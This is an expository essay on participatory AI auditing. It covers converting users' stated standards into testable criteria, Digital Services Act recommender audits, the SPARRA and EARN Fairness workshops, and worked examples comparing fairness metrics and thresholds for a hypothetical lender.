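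People can concede a point without being resigned to it. The participant who excused the bank, for example, may have thought that defaults matter. Habit also influences experts. Luo and colleagues note that experts often choose metrics because of legal requirements or their organisation's habits, and commonly apply one metric to several characteristics. Replacing participants with experts would therefore substitute the experts' habits for the participants'.

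Auditors can do more about the problem by asking separately whether a system is better than the available alternatives and whether it treats people as it should. A teenager with no supportive therapist might reasonably prefer a flawed chatbot to nothing and still think it should not sell their secrets to advertisers. An auditor who asked only whether the chatbot helped would miss the second opinion, and only that opinion contains a standard.

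### Legitimacy without power

An audit can also become the "participation washing" that Sloane and colleagues warned of. They distinguish three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, because the answers help to train AI. Participation as consultation is short-term, as when a city requires a workshop before it approves a building project. The experts may ignore what residents say. Participation as justice involves long partnerships that address the causes of harm. An organisation may get free work or a quick consultation and describe it as justice.

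Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, still describe participation as mostly short-term and consultative, and sometimes as a mask for hidden labour. A practitioner told Kallina, Bohné and Singh of pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Participatory audits could be especially useful to companies that want such answers, since one of the researchers behind these audits has suggested that vetting by diverse people could help to sell AI. A company could advertise that users had audited its product "against their own standards" when they had only filled in the company's checklist.

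Maas and Moreno Inglés want to give participation "teeth" through law, outside audits and different ownership of AI, and they think real control would include being able to refuse a system. These reforms would directly address participants' lack of power, but they need legislators or owners to act.

Organisers can make false claims about who wrote a standard easier to detect, without waiting for a new law, by publishing their prompts and worksheets, along with what participants wrote before anyone turned it into criteria. Pranav and colleagues published their worksheet, and Rezk and colleagues their protocol, so outsiders can see how much each team suggested to participants. Organisers could also record who declined to take part and why, since *Power to the People* counts refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. Otherwise, a company could report that every participant approved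 of its product without mentioning the people who walked out.

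## From a stated standard to a testable criterion

Participants' notes are rarely precise enough for an auditor to check. One person in the search workshops wrote, "I want to understand where the data is coming from". Two auditors could apply this note to the same search engine and reach opposite verdicts if one looked for a web address beside each result and the other looked for a description of the whole collection of pages. Before auditors can judge the search engine, someone has to turn the note into a criterion they can check against evidence.

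The restaurant inspector's rule about chilled food began as a wish for safe food. Somebody then chose temperature as the thing to measure, and settled on a limit of 8 °C, checked with a thermometer. In a participatory audit, the people who had the original wish should still be able to recognise it in the finished rule.

### Seven steps

The conversion can follow seven steps:

1. Record the statement in the participant's own words, along with the question that prompted it.
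2. Fix the concept, by asking what the participant means by a word such as "data" or "harmful".
3. Choose an observable sign of the concept, something that two people could look at and describe in the same way.
4. Set the pass level, which is how much or how often the sign must appear.
5. Name the evidence the auditor needs and the access to the system that it takes to get it.
6. Decide which verdicts the auditor may give, such as "pass", "fail" and "not determined".
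7. Return the criterion to the people who made the statement and ask whether it is still what they meant.

Auditors should finish all seven before they test anything, because an auditor who has already seen the results can set the pass level to get the verdict they want. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write that audits should compare a system's behaviour with "a predefined set of standards".

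Social scientists have long had to find observable signs for things like intelligence and social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these social science methods to computing. They distinguish a *construct*, such as a teacher's effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly, from its *operationalisation*, the measurement that stands in for it, such as pupils' test scores. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between the two.

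One example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window that opened when the person applied. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The system would then treat £2,000 as the monthly wage and reduce the benefit. The arithmetic was correct, but wages received in a fixed window are a poor measure of what someone earns in a month.

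Jacobs and Wallach recommend that designers of a measurement ask whether it is reliable and valid. A reliable measurement gives similar results when nothing has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though the teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A valid measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture, which even a perfectly reliable one can fail to do. Some American health systems picked patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost, assuming that the neediest patients cost the most. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs, so predicted cost was not a valid measure of need. Only 18% of the patients that one such model picked were Black.

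According to Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it. When auditors return a criterion to the people who wrote it, they test two aspects of validity, namely whether the measurement looks plausible and whether it covers everything those people had in mind. Auditors need other checks to find out whether the measurement also picks up something irrelevant.

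Jacobs and Wallach treat disagreements about what fairness means as disagreements about values, and want people to debate them openly. When those values are expressed only in mathematics, the people a system affects find it harder to take part. In an audit, this is a reason for participants to decide what the concept means and how much failure they will tolerate, while someone with technical training suggests what signs and evidence to look for. The two roles can't be fully separated, because measurement involves values too. For example, an auditor who counts only complaints written in English has made a decision about whose complaints matter.

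### Transparency: where the data comes from

The participant's note about data could refer to the publisher of each page, the collection the search engine searches, or the text used to train the ranking model. Rezk and colleagues filed it under the origins of the collection. But the same group also wrote "where the article is sourced from" in another note and told the educator's story about the Nelson Mandela website. Both seem to be about the publisher of a particular page.

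People who ask about data may also want to know someone's motives. *Information That Matters* reports a study in which 24 people questioned researchers about one of two systems, a tool that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for older people, before deciding whether it should be adopted. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask why an organisation wanted to use the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The educator's story fits the first pattern, since students needed to know who had written about Mandela to guess the writer's motives.

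Suppose the participants agree that they meant the publisher. The criterion could then be:

*For each of 50 queries chosen in advance, each of the top ten results shows the name of the person or organisation that publishes the page.*

The observable sign is the publisher's name, which is more useful than a web address because an address may not reveal who owns the site. The pass level is all 500 results, so the search engine fails if five show no name, although participants could have chosen to tolerate that many. The evidence is a set of dated screenshots, which any user can take without access to the code. The screenshots only show that a name is there, so auditors would have to look up a sample of the publishers to check that the names are right. They probably couldn't trace some of these publishers, and would record those results as "not determined".

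This criterion would work badly on the search engine in the workshops. All its pages came from Wikipedia, so the researchers could have met the criterion by printing "Wikipedia" beside every result, without telling the participants anything new. For an encyclopaedia, the more useful sources may be the references each article cites. The interface in the third task also listed a "source country" for each article, which differs from both. A criterion that is valid for one system may therefore need to look for a different sign in another, even if the participants' concern is the same.

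The participant also wanted to *understand* where the data came from, and displaying a label doesn't ensure that anyone reads or understands it. Auditors could test understanding by asking 30 users who published the third result and counting the correct answers. Asking users whether they understand is not enough. In *Information That Matters*, people became more confident after hearing explanations but had trouble assessing their own understanding.

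A test with 30 users costs more than a set of screenshots, and its result depends on who the users are, so participants might reasonably settle for checking the label. If they do, the report should describe the finding as one about labels, because readers could take "transparency: pass" to mean much more.

### Accountability: a reply to a report

Another participant asked for "a way for users to report results that aren't relevant or harmful". The participant almost certainly meant results that are irrelevant and results that are harmful, although the literal meaning is results that are neither relevant nor harmful. An auditor can confirm this by asking. Irrelevance and harm are also different complaints. A search engine might handle reports of irrelevant results by adjusting its ranking, without replying to anyone, but a person who reports a dangerous medical claim could expect an answer.

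The easiest sign to check is a button marked "Report". However, a company could connect the button to a mailbox that nobody reads. A better test is to send reports and see what happens:

*When a user reports a harmful result, the operator replies within 14 days, states what it has decided, and gives a reason that refers to the result in question.*

Over several weeks, the auditors might submit 20 reports about results that participants consider harmful, and require adequate replies to at least 18. They need only ordinary user accounts. They should avoid accounts that the operator could recognise, since it might answer known auditors more carefully. They should send genuine complaints, because invented ones waste the time of the staff who deal with real harm.

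The operator's replies need interpretation: "This result does not breach our policies" states a decision, but it is unclear whether it gives a reason that refers to the result. Two people can grade each reply separately and compare their grades. If they often disagree, they should clarify what counts as a reason before giving a verdict. Trying this on a few sample replies before the audit would help.

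An operator could reject all 20 complaints and still pass if it explained each rejection. This makes the criterion fair to an operator with good grounds for refusing, but it covers only part of what the participants wanted. Rezk and colleagues interpret the participants' idea of accountability as being able to "respond to, contest, or reshape" rankings. To cover reshaping, auditors would need another criterion, such as requiring the operator to correct a result within a week of accepting a complaint about it.

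The participant wrote nothing about a deadline, a reply or a reason. Whoever drafts the criterion adds all three, probably in keeping with what the participant meant, but the participant should have the chance to reject them. Someone who only wanted to warn the company may not care about getting a reply.

"Accountability" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Rezk and colleagues list it with transparency and fairness as a standard users might set for a system, and also call it the objective of the audit. The standard concerns how the operator treats people who complain, while the objective concerns whether the operator must answer to a forum for the auditors' findings on any subject.

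Meeting an accountability criterion is different from being held to account by the audit. A search engine that answers all 20 complaints in a week meets the criterion, but the audit holds nobody to account if its report goes unused. If the search engine ignores every complaint, it fails the criterion, yet the audit achieves its aim when a regulator then demands an explanation. An audit without an accountability criterion, such as one that only checks publishers' names, can still serve accountability if its results reach the regulator.

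### Five tests of a suitable criterion

Accountants test criteria before using them for *assurance*, which means giving an independent conclusion that other people can rely on, for instance about a company's report on its carbon emissions. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Kim and colleagues use "assurance" differently, to mean constructive evaluation throughout a system's development, and describe audits as more punitive, but the five tests are useful for both.

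The table applies them to the note about data and to the criterion about publishers' names.

| Test | What it requires | "I want to understand where the data is coming from" | The top ten results show their publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusion helps its readers to make a decision | Strong, since a user raised it | Weaker if users meant the whole collection |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could change their decision | Unclear, because "the data" has no boundary | Leaves out the collection and the training data |
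| Reliability | Different auditors reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances | Weak | Strong |
| Neutrality | The criterion does not favour a particular verdict | Unclear until someone chooses what to check | Strong if auditors choose the queries fairly |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the conclusion means | Seems clear, but readers may understand it differently | Strong |

User-set standards probably fail most often on reliability. Participants write in ordinary language for people in the same room, who can ask what they mean, but an auditor who wasn't there has only the text. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants in the workshops on a hospital risk score found it fairly easy to name harms but did not name them very precisely.

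Users' standards are also likely to be incomplete, because people set standards for problems they have met or can imagine. In the search workshops, resistance to tampering was not among the four most common themes in the opening notes. Participants later missed the planted result, and an audit that used only those themes would not have looked for it either. Experts' lists have gaps too. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants in the hospital and child-attachment workshops gave examples of impacts that current taxonomies of AI risk do not include. An audit could combine participants' standards with an expert list, as long as the report shows where each criterion came from.

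The neutrality test addresses the objection that users are biased. A rejected borrower who helps set a standard for a lender has a stake in the verdict, but so does the lender, and either can still write a neutral criterion. "The lender gives every rejected applicant a reason" favours neither side, whereas "The lender treats people like me badly" assumes the answer. A set of neutral criteria can still be slanted if they all measure harm, because a reader then couldn't tell whether the system does more good than bad.

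Turning a standard into a testable criterion usually makes it more reliable but somewhat less relevant. Auditors can agree on whether a name appears on a screen, but the participant might not have cared about names. Keeping the participant's exact words carries the opposite risk, that nobody else can reproduce the finding. Taking the criterion back to the participant is the best protection against losing relevance, but it is also the step organisers are most likely to skip, since participants have usually gone home by then.

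### Professional auditors and Article 27

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is a useful source of criteria because it is detailed, regulators can enforce it, and it applies to recommender systems that millions of people use. According to *Recommender Systems*, an online summary of the rules, platforms must disclose which criteria matter most in recommending content, why they matter, and whether and how users' behaviour influences the recommendations. Lay or professional auditors could use these points as a checklist.

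The checklist still leaves much to convert. KPMG and EY, which disagreed about Article 27(1), also used different tests for Article 27(3), under which a platform with several options must let users choose between them and change their choice at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes what the auditors of three companies say they did:

| Company | Auditor | What the auditor checked |
|---|---|---|
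| YouTube | EY | Whether recommendations differed before and after a change of options |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | EY | Whether users could easily reach a control and change their choice at any time |
| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the options altered recommendations appropriately throughout the whole evaluation period |

By these descriptions, a control connected to nothing could pass the Facebook check but would fail the YouTube one. A control that worked in March and broke in June might pass the YouTube check if the auditors looked in March, but it should fail KPMG's test. The auditors may have done more than the quoted passages mention. Even so, EY chose different observable signs for the same paragraph of the law, so professional training does not guarantee that auditors will derive the same test from a standard.

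EY concluded that the options on YouTube influenced recommendations, and that the control on Meta's platforms was available and easy to reach. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the period, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system. This was partly because the test was more demanding than checking that a control appears on the screen, for which an auditor would rarely lack evidence.

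Fabbri responds by proposing interpretations of the article's key terms and a standard for compliance. A shared standard would give platforms less reason to look for a lenient auditor. Fabbri's comparison of the Instagram, TikTok and YouTube audits first appeared in a 2025 paper with Ludovico Boratto.

Article 27(3) requires the control to be "directly and easily accessible", a phrase that shows why such definitions are needed. The auditor EY used these words to describe the control on Facebook. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram, arguing among other things that the option to turn off recommendations based on profiling was hard to find and therefore not directly and easily accessible. EY and Bits of Freedom may have looked at different controls or at different times, but the phrase alone doesn't specify the maximum number of taps allowed to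 reach the control.

Bits of Freedom's other complaints are closer to finished criteria because they turn a vague worry about users' control into something observable. The group said the apps went back to profiled recommendations when users closed and reopened them, or moved between sections such as the home page and the short-video feed. Anyone with a phone can test the first complaint by choosing the chronological feed, closing the app, reopening it and recording which feed appears.

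Users could also help test the article's requirement that a platform's terms be in plain language, since ordinary readers are well placed to judge this. Auditors could give the relevant passage to 20 users and ask each to name two things that affect what they see. Participants could decide that at least 16 must succeed. This threshold would not bind a regulator or a court, but either could use the result as evidence of how intelligible the text is.

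### The SPARRA and SAM workshops

The fullest evidence of what lay auditors can do in this process comes from the Glasgow-led workshops on SPARRA, the Scottish health service's risk score, and the School Attachment Monitor (SAM). SAM uses recordings of children aged five to nine to help child psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. The 17 lay auditors looked for impacts, considered how to measure them and suggested how auditing tools should work.

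An early paper by Di Campli San Vito and colleagues describes three of the workshops in detail. All three were about SPARRA and took place between October and December 2024, and each lasted two hours. The researchers picked 12 of 96 applicants, aged 20 to 74, and gave priority to people from under-represented and marginalised groups. Ten returned for the second workshop and nine for the third.

In the first workshop, participants discussed when SPARRA should be audited, by whom and with what information. They wanted audits before release and at every major change, and asked for a wide range of documents, including privacy policies and details of the data. They then filled in a matrix showing whom the scores would affect and whether each effect was good or bad. The facilitators condensed the bad effects into a list of seven harms.

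In the second workshop, participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact. Most ratings were close together, but participants clearly considered one harm the most important: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses". The facilitators explained what measures are and how auditors use them as criteria, and showed how SPARRA's performance and fairness were already being assessed. Participants then tried to devise their own measures, first alone and then in groups.

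They found this much harder than naming harms. It took them a long time, and their measures often had no direct connection to the harm. They mostly chose simple comparisons. One proposal was to check whether patients with low access to resources had the same average score as everyone else, on the assumption that SPARRA has too little data about those patients to score them accurately.

Equal average scores would be a poor sign of accuracy. Suppose 30% of patients with low access and 20% of other patients will need emergency admission. If SPARRA gave both groups an average risk of 20%, it would pass the participants' test but underestimate the risk for the patients they were worried about. If it gave the correct averages, 30% and 20%, it would fail. The auditor could instead compare each group's average score with the share of that group who later had an emergency admission.

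Even this would not measure the whole harm. The participants were worried about late diagnoses, and an inaccurate score is only one possible cause. An auditor would also need to know when patients were diagnosed and whether doctors had acted on the score. Emergency admissions may also be a misleading sign of need, as costs were for the American patients, if some people have trouble getting to a hospital.

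A more basic obstacle was that nobody could identify the patients with low access. Participants suggested using income or employment status, but SPARRA does not use this information, and its underlying data does not include it. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that developers might have to collect more data before some audits can go ahead. However, patients might not want the health service to record their income to check a risk score. Until participants and the health service agree on a way round the problem, the only possible verdict on this criterion is "not determined".

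Participants had difficulty with measures partly because they lacked support. Eva Fringi, one of the study's lead authors, said in the University of Glasgow's announcement that they struggled to work out measures on their own but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of how others had used metrics. For the auditing tool they sketched in the third workshop, they asked for definitions of metrics, information about the data behind each measurement and a way to set the level at which a system passes. They evidently wanted to make these decisions but needed help.

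Giving participants more help also gives facilitators more influence. A participant who sees three example metrics may choose one of them. In the SPARRA case, the facilitators had shown the group the measures already in use. If the examples all compare averages, participants may never think of comparing predictions with what happened to patients. Organisers could show different kinds of examples, including some without numbers, and record what participants suggested before seeing them.

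### A verdict besides pass and fail

The researchers started by looking for risks and harms, but participants in the SPARRA and SAM workshops wanted audits to record benefits as well. They also felt constrained by having to mark parts of a system as passed or failed, and proposed a third option for impacts that fit neither.

A third verdict, besides pass and fail, can mean that an impact is ambiguous or that evidence is missing. The participants wanted it for ambiguous impacts. For example, a high SPARRA score might get a patient earlier care but also cause months of worry. More data would not turn this into a pass or a fail, because the patient may value the care and resent the worry. In KPMG's audit of TikTok, the options either worked throughout the period or they didn't, but the auditors lacked the evidence to find out.

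An audit should label these cases separately, for example as "mixed" and "not determined", because they call for different responses. When a result is mixed, someone has to weigh the good against the bad, or the auditor has to split the criterion in two and judge care and worry separately. A result that is not determined needs more evidence, and the report should name whoever is withholding it. With a single label, a company that refused to share its data could get the same verdict as one whose product had real advantages and drawbacks.

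Too many "mixed" verdicts would make an audit useless, and almost any impact is mixed for somebody. Auditors can limit these verdicts by deciding beforehand what counts as mixed. For instance, they could reserve the label for features that one group of participants says helped them and another says harmed them.

### Different routes for different access

The SPARRA and SAM workshops were part of the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project. In the project's clickable diagram for auditors, O'Hara and colleagues give predictive and generative applications separate routes because they raise different concerns. Predictive applications, like a risk score, tend to raise questions of bias and fairness, while generative ones, like a program that writes summaries, may produce misinformation or offensive text. Auditors then indicate whether their access to the system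 is transparent, translucent or opaque, which roughly means full, partial or limited to its output. Each route includes practical steps such as identifying an event, analysing outputs and completing a report. Hovering over a technical term shows its definition.

An auditor's level of access can change which sign they can use. If participants want to know what the search engine's collection of pages contains, an auditor with full access can count the pages from each publisher. One with partial access might have to rely on a summary from the company and check a sample. An outsider can only run many searches and count the publishers that appear. That count also reflects what the ranking favours, so it could be heavily American even if the collection is balanced.

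Auditors should find out what access they have before they promise participants a particular criterion. But they should not drop a standard just because it is hard to test from outside, since a secretive company would then face fewer criteria than an open one. It is better to keep the criterion, record it as "not determined" and state what access would have settled it.

O'Hara and colleagues present the diagram as an early version that still needs testing in different fields. They planned to build it into an online workbench, and the project released a free, open-source one in February 2026. As the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) explains, an audit with the workbench has four stages:

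1. The audit's instigator, for instance an organisation that has built an AI application or is thinking of buying one, describes it in non-technical language.
2. The instigator invites people to take part, including users and those whom the application's decisions will affect.
3. The participants identify good and bad impacts, create metrics for them and assess whether the application can meet their criteria. It passes or fails by the criteria that each participant has set.
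4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to draw up an action plan.

Most of the conversion from stated standard to testable criterion happens in the third stage. The workbench includes benefits, as the participants advised, and lets each participant keep a separate standard, so they don't have to agree on one definition of harm. But the announcement mentions only pass and fail, although participants in the earlier workshops had asked for a third option. The team says it is still refining the tool.

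The instigator strongly influences the criteria. Participants who learn about an application from its owner's description will mainly set standards for what the description mentions. If a hospital doesn't mention that its risk score uses postcodes, participants are unlikely to write a criterion about them. An independent person could check the description against the system's documentation before participants read it.

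The results also go back to the instigator, who decides what to do about them. This suits an organisation that wants to improve its product or avoid a bad purchase. If the audit is meant to provide accountability, the participants would need to agree at the start that the criteria and verdicts will also go to a regulator or another outside body. They would also need to keep the individual verdicts. If nine participants pass an application and three fail it, the instigator could report that it met the standards of 75% of users, and a regulator would not learn that the three were the only patients in the group.

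## Turning a fairness standard into a metric and a threshold

Fairness is hard to turn into a criterion because two people who both want a lender to "treat young people fairly" may disagree about what to count. One may want the lender to approve young applicants as often as everyone else, while the other may want equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. A fairness metric makes either standard exact, but the same lender can meet one and fail the other.

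### One lender and six metrics

Suppose a lender's model decides on 200 applications. An applicant is creditworthy if they would repay the loan.

| | Under-25s | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy | 50 | 70 |
| Approved | 45 | 60 |
| Approved and creditworthy | 40 | 56 |

Four common metrics compare groups. In the formulas, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model approves an applicant, $Y=1$ means the applicant is creditworthy, $G$ is the applicant's group, and $L$ is a factor that seems a legitimate reason for treating applicants differently. $P$ is a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among". A lender fully meets a metric if the proportion is the same in both groups.

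| Metric | What it compares | Formula | Under-25s | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval among all applicants | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$ | 45% | 60% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval among the creditworthy | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Approval among those who would default | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ | 10% | 13% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval among applicants who share a legitimate factor | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L, G)$ | Depends on the factor | Depends on the factor |

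The lender fails one participant's fairness standard and meets another's, and both findings are correct. The first participant wants approval rates for the two age groups to be within 10 percentage points of each other, but they differ by 15. The second wants creditworthy people to have the same chance of approval at any age, and the lender approves 80% of them in each group (40 of 50 and 56 of 70).

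The metrics also need different evidence. An auditor can check demographic parity from the lender's decisions alone. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as one reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. Equal opportunity and predictive equality also depend on who would have repaid, which nobody knows for refused applicants.

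For conditional statistical parity, someone has to choose the legitimate factor. Suppose it is having savings:

| | Under-25s | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with savings | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Approved, without savings | 21 of 70 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The lender now passes perfectly, because the whole 15-point gap comes from fewer young people having savings. But young people have had less time to save, so a participant could object that having savings is a stand-in for age. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines this metric for decisions about detaining defendants before trial, and notes that "legitimate" factors with no link to race or other protected traits are hard to find.

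The other two metrics compare individuals. Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would get the same decision if they belonged to a different group. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, measure it by changing only the applicant's recorded group, running the model again and counting how often the decision stays the same:

$$\text{Counterfactual fairness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i, a_i) = \hat{y}(x_i, a_i')\right]$$

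Here $a_i$ is the applicant's real group, $a_i'$ is the other group, $x_i$ is every other input to the model, and the bold 1 counts each decision that does not change. A model that does not use age as an input scores 100% for age, even if it approves far fewer young people. The calculation also keeps a 24-year-old's savings the same when it switches their age group, though the same person at 44 would probably have more.

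Consistency asks whether similar people get similar decisions. It compares the decision for each applicant with the average decision for the five most similar applicants, the set $S_i$:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in S_i}\hat{y}_j\right|$$

If the lender refuses an applicant (0) but approves four of the five most similar ones (an average of 0.8), the difference for that applicant is 0.8. The score depends on how the auditor defines "similar", and a lender that refused everybody would score 100%.

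### From a metric to a threshold

Someone has to set a threshold before a 15-point gap in approval rates can count as a pass or a fail. Developers often allow a difference of about 10 points, and the lender fails by that standard.

Another common threshold, the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, the rule treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 45/60, or 75%, so the lender fails this test too.

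Under the four-fifths rule, the gap allowed between two groups' approval rates depends on the favoured group's rate. The rule allows a gap of 12 percentage points when that rate is 60%, 18 points when it is 90%, and two points when it is 10%. The 80% ratio is easy to mistake for a fixed limit of 20 points, which would let the lender pass. A participant who wants "no more than 20% unfairness" therefore has to specify what the 20% refers to, such as a gap in percentage points or a share of the favoured group's approval rate.

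### The EARN Fairness study

EARN stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether people without AI training could choose metrics on their own and then agree on them as a group. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 to act as decision subjects, although the model made no actual decisions about them. The researchers had trained it on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, and it classified 76% of 200 test applicants correctly.

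Each participant spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool. The tool explained eight metrics with charts and individual cases, and showed how the model treated people by age, gender and foreign-worker status. Besides the six metrics above, it covered equalized odds, which requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality, and the outcome test, which requires approved applicants in each group to be equally likely to be creditworthy. The tool used experts' credit ratings to determine who counted as creditworthy, but participants could change a rating they doubted and see how the metrics changed.

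Participants then ranked their three favourite metrics. These were their first choices:

| Metric | Sole first choice | Joint first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 4 | 2 |
| Consistency | 3 | 2 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 0 |
| Demographic parity, predictive equality, outcome test | 0 | 0 |

The first-choice totals in the paper's text (7, 6, 5, 1 and 1) add up to 20, although there were only 18 participants. The table of individual answers shows that two participants ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, and the totals include them under both.

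No participant ranked demographic parity first and only two ranked it third, although it is the metric AI researchers use most. Many participants wanted to compare people in similar circumstances. One, imagining being a manager, thought it fairer to compare managers with each other than with people in different jobs. Another objected that grouping people by employment and credit history would also be unfair, because age could affect both. A third had doubts about counterfactual fairness, because changing someone's recorded age barely affected the model's predictions even though there was a clear difference between age groups.

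Demographic parity was no more popular in *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by largely the same team. The study analysed the choices of 26 people who matched fairness metrics to features such as gender or number of dependents. None of their 128 pairings used demographic parity, and 20 of the 26 people used different metrics for different features. The most common choice for foreign-worker status was equalized odds, while for age it was counterfactual fairness. The study used the same credit data and a similar tool, so it is weak evidence about what people would want from other systems, such as those used in hiring.

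An auditor can calculate the three favourite metrics in the EARN study, like demographic parity, without knowing who would have repaid. However, conditional statistical parity and consistency require applicants' details, and counterfactual fairness requires rerunning the model. An outsider who has only each group's approval rates may have to use demographic parity, which nobody in the study put first.

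### The participants' thresholds

EARN participants also set three thresholds, one for each kind of fairness. Group fairness concerns a single characteristic, such as gender, and subgroup fairness concerns a combination, such as gender and age. For both, a model counts as fair if the gap is below the threshold. For individual fairness, the model's score must be above the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

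| Kind of fairness | Mean threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 9.28% | 0–30% |
| Subgroup | 13.00% | 0–32% |
| Individual | 92.44% | 70–100% |

Luo and colleagues describe these thresholds as relatively strict compared with the law and most practice, but the group mean is only slightly stricter than the 10-point convention, and the subgroup mean is more lenient. A limit of 9.28 points is stricter than the four-fifths rule only if the favoured group's approval rate is above about 46%.

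Some participants allowed more leeway for subgroups because more factors were involved. There is also a statistical reason for this. The tool reported the largest gap between any two subgroups. Three characteristics with two values each produce eight subgroups, which form 28 pairs. The largest of 28 gaps will usually be bigger than a single gap between men and women, even if the model is no less fair.

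The tool may have influenced the thresholds, because as participants moved the slider to set them, dots turned green or red to show which metrics the model passed. In the study where participants wrote 47 criteria of their own, Luo and colleagues avoided this by showing the results only after participants had set their thresholds. Most of those thresholds were still between 0% and 20%.

### How three teams reached agreement

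The researchers then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to choose or define a metric that every member approved, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

Team 1 voted out the least popular metrics, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member complained that equalising groups could favour one of two people with the same income, while another thought it selfish to look only at individuals. The team agreed to apply conditional statistical parity to subgroups first and keep counterfactual fairness as a kind of appeal for anyone who complained. The member who proposed this wanted to judge such a person "a second time".

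The members of Team 2 explained their rankings in turn, but nobody changed their mind. A vote on a shared top three also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested using conditional statistical parity for subgroups, followed by a check on individuals. Most wanted that check to be counterfactual fairness, but one wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

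Only five people came to Team 3's session, and two of them dominated it. One argued for removing the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status before considering anything else, and the other for comparing people with similar jobs or savings. The first argument prevailed, so the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, applied to subgroups defined by at least age and gender.

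### What the agreements left open

All three teams agreed by combining metrics, which let most members keep something they wanted, but one member of Team 1 got none of their preferences. This person had ranked consistency, the outcome test and equal opportunity, and preferred groups to subgroups. The team chose two other metrics and applied the group-level one to subgroups. The unanimous result doesn't show whether the discussion changed this person's mind or they gave way so that the session could end.

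The teams also agreed on metrics but did not set a joint threshold. Team 1's members had individually set limits of 2, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 25 points on the gap between subgroups. If the largest gap were 15 points, three of them would pass the model and three would fail it, even though they had all approved the metric.

Averaging the participants' limits would not settle their disagreement. The mean group threshold across the study is 9.28 points, but nobody chose a limit between 8 and 10. A model with a gap of 9 points would meet the average limit, yet half of the 18 participants set stricter limits and would call it unfair. An audit report that described 9.28 points as "the users' threshold" would attribute to them a compromise they never made.

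A team that combines metrics also needs a rule for mixed results. Suppose a model passes Team 1's test for subgroups but fails counterfactual fairness. The team's agreement does not determine whether the model fails the audit or whether some applicants should just get a second decision. In Luo and colleagues' study of self-written criteria, 13 of the 18 participants gave rules for combining their own criteria. Eight required a certain number of criteria to be met, including two who required all of them, and five required only their top few. An audit team could agree on such a rule before testing.

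### When a lender cannot satisfy everyone

Some disagreements remain even if everyone negotiates well, because the metrics conflict mathematically. Bargh and colleagues give a short proof. Let $p$ be a group's *base rate*, here the share of its applicants who are creditworthy. Let $t$ be the approval rate among the creditworthy and $f$ the approval rate among those who would default. The group's overall approval rate is

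$$q = p\,t + (1-p)f$$

If a lender meets both equal opportunity and predictive equality, $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, and the gap in approval rates is

$$q_1 - q_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(t - f)$$

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if $t = f$, which means that the model approves people who would default as readily as people who would repay. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second case with an invented bank that approves 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, among both young and experienced workers. The bank satisfies all three metrics but is no better than a lottery at selecting people who would repay.

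The lender's two groups have base rates of 50% and 70%. If the lender kept $t$ at 80% and brought $f$ to 10% in both groups, approval rates would still differ by 14 points. A perfect model would widen the gap to 20 points, because it would approve exactly the people who would repay.

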